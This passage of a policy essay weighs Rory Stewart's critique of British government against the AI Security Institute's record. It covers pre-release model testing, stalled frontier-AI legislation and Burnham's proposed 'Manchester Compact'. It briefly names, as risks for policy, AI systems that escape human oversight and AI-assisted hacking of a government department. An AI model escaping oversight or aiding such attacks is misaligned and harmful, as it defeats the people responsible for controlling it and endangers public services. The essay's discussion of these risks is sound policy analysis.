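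Slater puts more of the blame on officials than Stewart does. Stewart thinks officials work round ministers largely because ministers are ignorant and soon leave. Slater says officials win promotion by "handling" awkward moments for ministers, whatever happens to the policy afterwards, and that he has never seen a minister stop them from learning how things work on the ground. If he is right, better ministers with longer terms would help less than Stewart hopes. Like Stewart, Slater left government on bad terms, losing his job after the exam results fiasco of 2020. But he is more credible because he is criticising his own profession.

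Stewart admitted at Chatham House that he was talking in "anecdotes, or parables", and predicted that readers would call him a narcissist who was bitter about losing to Johnson. He answered that people should take seriously the possibility that Johnson really was a terrible prime minister. That more or less deals with the charge of bitterness, which wouldn't make his account false anyway, but not with his reliance on anecdotes. Stewart chose which stories to tell, the officials in them have not given their side, and nobody else can confirm most of what happened in his meetings. Many others, including some from the other party, share his complaint about slow delivery. Liam Byrne, a Labour minister in 2008–10, called the civil service's lack of delivery capability "appalling".

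Skidelsky's objection is harder to answer. He argues that by blaming incompetence Stewart overlooks the damage done by George Osborne's budget cuts between 2010 and 2016, and that Stewart never settles whether Britain was short of able people or its problems had outgrown its institutions. Prisons are an awkward case for Stewart. The government cut the number of frontline prison officers by about a quarter in the early 2010s, and violence then rose sharply. An expert minister with ten years in the job would still have had too few officers. Stewart could reply that ministers who understood prisons would have foreseen the violence, but they would still have had to persuade Osborne.

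## Has Britain built a state that can handle AI, and would his reforms help?

The best counterexample to Stewart's picture of British government is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the public body that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models. Rishi Sunak's government started it in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about AI for years, was its first chair. He reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary without the usual layers of officials in between, and hired researchers from AI companies and universities.

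Unlike most of Whitehall, AISI recruited people for what they already knew. By 2025 it was advertising technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, with an allowance on top of the ordinary salary. The leading AI companies can pay several times that, so some of the staff are presumably there because they think the work matters. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said the institute had "over a hundred" technical experts. Its share of recent spending is unclear. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that within days of taking office the new government was under pressure to clarify its funding for AI. The Budget later added £500 million, but that has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of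 models.

AISI needs access to models before their public release, and Britain got this access by asking for it. Matt Clifford, who now presents the AI series with Stewart, was Sunak's representative for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week after the summit, and two days before he returned to the private sector, he gave evidence to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In the transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he describes an agreement between nine AI companies, the G7 countries and a few others, under which the companies would let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them.

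Clifford gave two reasons why companies should not do all of this testing themselves. They don't know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats, which security agencies handle, and they are competing to release models quickly. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but Clifford expected heavy pressure to release the next version sooner, since a model has no customers while it is being tested. He also said that governments should be able to test a model in every form the public will get, so if users will be able to retrain it, testers must be able to do that too. AISI's agreements, he said, barred companies from using its test questions in later models.

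Clifford was describing his own work and was pleased with it. He admitted that in the summer he would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. By November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on the risks, and Yoshua Bengio had agreed to chair a scientific report. China took no part in the testing agreement. Even so, this was quick and fairly careful work by a government that Stewart was calling incapable of seriousness in the same few weeks.

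But the circumstances were unusual. The prime minister personally wanted it, outsiders on short appointments did much of it, and the subject was too new for any ministry to have an established way of working on it. Emran Mian, the permanent official who worked alongside Clifford, had a more typical career. Before he took charge of digital technologies, he had been a director general for regeneration and had held the same rank at the Department for Education.

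AISI has worked under three prime ministers and outlasted the ministry that housed it. Its findings also reach the prime minister. On Sunday 29 November 2026, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham repeated the warning to a committee of senior MPs the next day and asked AISI to publish the letter, a far more engaged response than that of a minister reading out a line about Burundi that somebody had put in his folder.

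### Inspectors without an act

Narayan began his speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. So it created an inspectorate, at first with four men for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and Stewart would surely agree.

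But AISI has the opposite problem. The inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill and punish its owner. AISI has far more experts than there were inspectors, but it can't demand a model from a company, delay a release, or fine anyone who ignores its results. When it found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, it could do little more than tell ministers and the public. In Stan (2026), *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, the minister argues that testing is not enough, though his remedy is better defences. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he says that companies should "not release the system" if they cannot control the risks, but no law obliges them to comply.

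Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim without naming a bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within the next year. Early in 2025 ministers held the bill back, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. That summer they delayed it again, planning a wider bill instead that would also cover copyright.

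By the autumn of 2026 Narayan was saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he defended this position at the Labour conference by saying Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, because it lacks the power stations and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners but is not forbidden to train it. Even a real ban on training in Britain would not cover models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

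Burnham went further than his minister had, at least in tone. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he told MPs on 30 November. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
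- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and is out of the hands of bad actors.

The third is close to giving AISI's work a formal basis everywhere. But Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, and the summit that would agree the compact isn't until November 2027.

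Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a British law requiring independent testing before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his fear that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took such a step. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. The head of MI6 had just called for testing before release to become the norm. The governing Labour party is divided over whether Britain can regulate AI on its own. Liam Byrne, the former Labour minister who found the civil service's delivery appalling, thinks Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

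The government has a cyber security bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and bring data centres under the rules. In October ministers said they would consider using it to cover some AI risks, including AI systems that escape human oversight. In late November hackers, probably helped by AI, attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham responded with an urgent investigation and an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill should cover government services. The amendment resembles the examples of weak government in Stewart's memoir. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

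### Ignorance, growth or dependence

Stewart's account would attribute the missing law to ministers not understanding AI. The government took a similar position in 2023, when Sunak said he was in no rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That was a fair argument for setting up AISI first, but it has weakened every year since because AISI has been building that understanding. Burnham had AISI's letter when he addressed MPs, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, so he is not held back by a lack of advice.

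Although Narayan's copyright claim looks more like ignorance, it seems likelier that he wanted a reason to avoid a bill and chose a bad one, which would be closer to Stewart's complaint about slogans. By then he had held the AI brief for about a year and could consult AISI's experts and the government's lawyers.

A second explanation is that ministers understood the risks and preferred growth. Clifford's career in government supports this. In January 2025 Keir Starmer published Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which had fifty recommendations, mostly about data centres, skills and getting firms and public services to use AI. The government accepted nearly all of them, and Clifford advised Starmer on carrying them out until that summer. Clifford had earlier explained to MPs why companies could not be left to test their own models, so it is hard to argue that ministers had nobody to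 tell them about the dangers. They could reasonably think that a poor country with weak productivity needs AI more than most, and that a hasty law would drive investment elsewhere. Narayan still talks this way. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that he wants a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Preferring growth may be the wrong choice, but on this explanation ministers made it deliberately, and a cabinet of experts might make it too.

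Reynolds gave the third explanation, dependence on American companies. They make most of the frontier models that Britain uses and could sell them elsewhere. Constantin also describes a narrower worry among officials, that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Companies show AISI unfinished models partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, calls this a "delicate path". The US government also has a role, since AISI's autumn evaluations of the newest models followed work with it as well as with the developers.

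There are reasons to doubt that the companies would leave Britain. They already submit models for testing, so a legal duty to do the same should add little burden unless they were planning to stop. The European Union has had binding rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and American companies still sell there, though they have sometimes released products later. But Britain is a much smaller market, with about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million. A legal duty also brings fines and delays, and other countries might copy it, so a company could decide that leaving Britain was worthwhile as a warning to them. Reynolds may be right that Britain is too small to do this alone, but his case would be stronger if the government had published any estimate of what the companies would lose by leaving.

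By December 2026, dependence seems to explain the most, because the business secretary himself gives it as the reason and it fits the delay of early 2025. The desire for growth explains much of the rest. Better-informed ministers would not escape either, although they might be better at judging whether a company is bluffing.

Turnover, another of the four faults, fits the record better than ignorance does. A contested bill can easily take more than a year from first draft to final vote, and technology secretaries lasted about fourteen months on average. The promise passed from Kyle to Liz Kendall and then to a government that abolished their ministry. But either of them could have published a draft if they had been determined to.

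### Stewart's reforms, applied to AI

Stewart has not offered his reforms as AI policy, so we can only infer whether they would help. Two of them, the two-year minimum term and the three weeks of training, would cost little money.

The minimum term would help, though less than Stewart might hope. A two-year guarantee for Narayan would run out in September 2027, two months before the summit at which Burnham wants to agree his compact. An election or a change of prime minister would break the guarantee. The guarantee would also protect a bad minister from dismissal for two years, and Clifford told MPs that "12 months is a long time in AI".

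Three weeks of training would be enough for a minister to learn what a test of a model can and cannot reveal, who sells what to whom, and which laws already apply. The minister would at least know what to ask AISI. Some of the technical content would be out of date within months, so the training would need repeating. The training wouldn't have changed Reynolds's answer, which rests on a judgement about bargaining power.

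If half the cabinet were experts, as Stewart would like, only one or two of those ministers would be AI specialists. The rest would know fields such as hospitals or prisons, and they could be more valuable for everyday uses of AI, because a health secretary who has worked in a hospital can guess how staff will misuse a diagnostic tool. Relying on experts is harder for frontier AI. Many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies or invest in the industry, as Clifford does, and the experts disagree, as Bengio and Arvind Narayanan do. Choosing an expert would therefore partly mean choosing the policy, and a prime minister without expertise in AI would still be making that choice.

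His electoral reforms would work much more slowly, because the first Parliament elected under new rules would be years away. Open primaries would let any voter in a constituency help choose a party's candidate, which normally only party members can do. Stewart himself was selected this way, at an open meeting in Penrith in 2009. Proportional representation would match each party's seats to its votes, making safe seats rarer and coalitions more common. MPs chosen under these systems might defy the whips more often, and an MP such as Byrne might find it easier to force a vote on AI testing. But neither reform selects for technical knowledge. Americans have held primaries for over a century, and Congress isn't known for understanding technology well.

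Decentralisation, Stewart's main answer, makes sense for the local use of AI because mayors and councils are closer to the results of their decisions. A council that tries out software for planning applications or social care can see within months whether it works. A failure affects only one town, and neighbouring councils can copy what succeeds. Officials would also be less able to hide behind "remote monitoring", because the people affected live nearby. But each council that buys its own systems also has to defend them, and many councils have few technical staff.

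Almost none of this applies to frontier models. A company releases a model everywhere at once, so a mistake in one place affects the others. Testing for the worst risks requires secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that no council holds. AISI has only a hundred or so experts. If Britain divided them among a dozen mayors, each would get eight or nine, and the companies would have to hand their unreleased models to twelve separate offices. Reynolds fears that Britain is too small to bargain with these companies, and a city region is smaller still. Even Burnham, who was mayor of Greater Manchester for nine years and is the best-known advocate of devolution in British politics, has as prime minister moved AI strategy to the centre of government and put himself in the chair.

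Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020, agrees with Stewart that ministers are ignorant, that officials change jobs too often, and that politicians care most about the next day's news. But while Stewart wants to spread power, Cummings wants to concentrate it in small teams of specialists near the prime minister, free of the normal rules on hiring and spending. He has long seen AI as a source of national power that Westminster neglects, and in January 2020 he advertised for data scientists, mathematicians and "weirdos" to work in Downing Street.

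AISI looks much more like Cummings's idea of government than Stewart's. One of its directors, Henry de Zoete, worked with Cummings at the Department for Education and on the Brexit campaign. The model's weakness is that it depends on the prime minister's interest. Cummings lost his job after sixteen months. AISI has survived two changes of prime minister, but so far all three prime ministers have wanted it.

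Alan Rusbridger, who edited the Guardian for twenty years, is gloomier than either man and thinks politicians have no hope of keeping up with AI. He is probably right if that means understanding each new model as it arrives, which many AI researchers can't do either. But ministers don't keep up with cancer drugs. They rely on a regulator that employs people who can understand the trials, and Parliament gave it the power to refuse a drug a licence. Britain has hired people with similar expertise in AI but has not yet given them comparable power.
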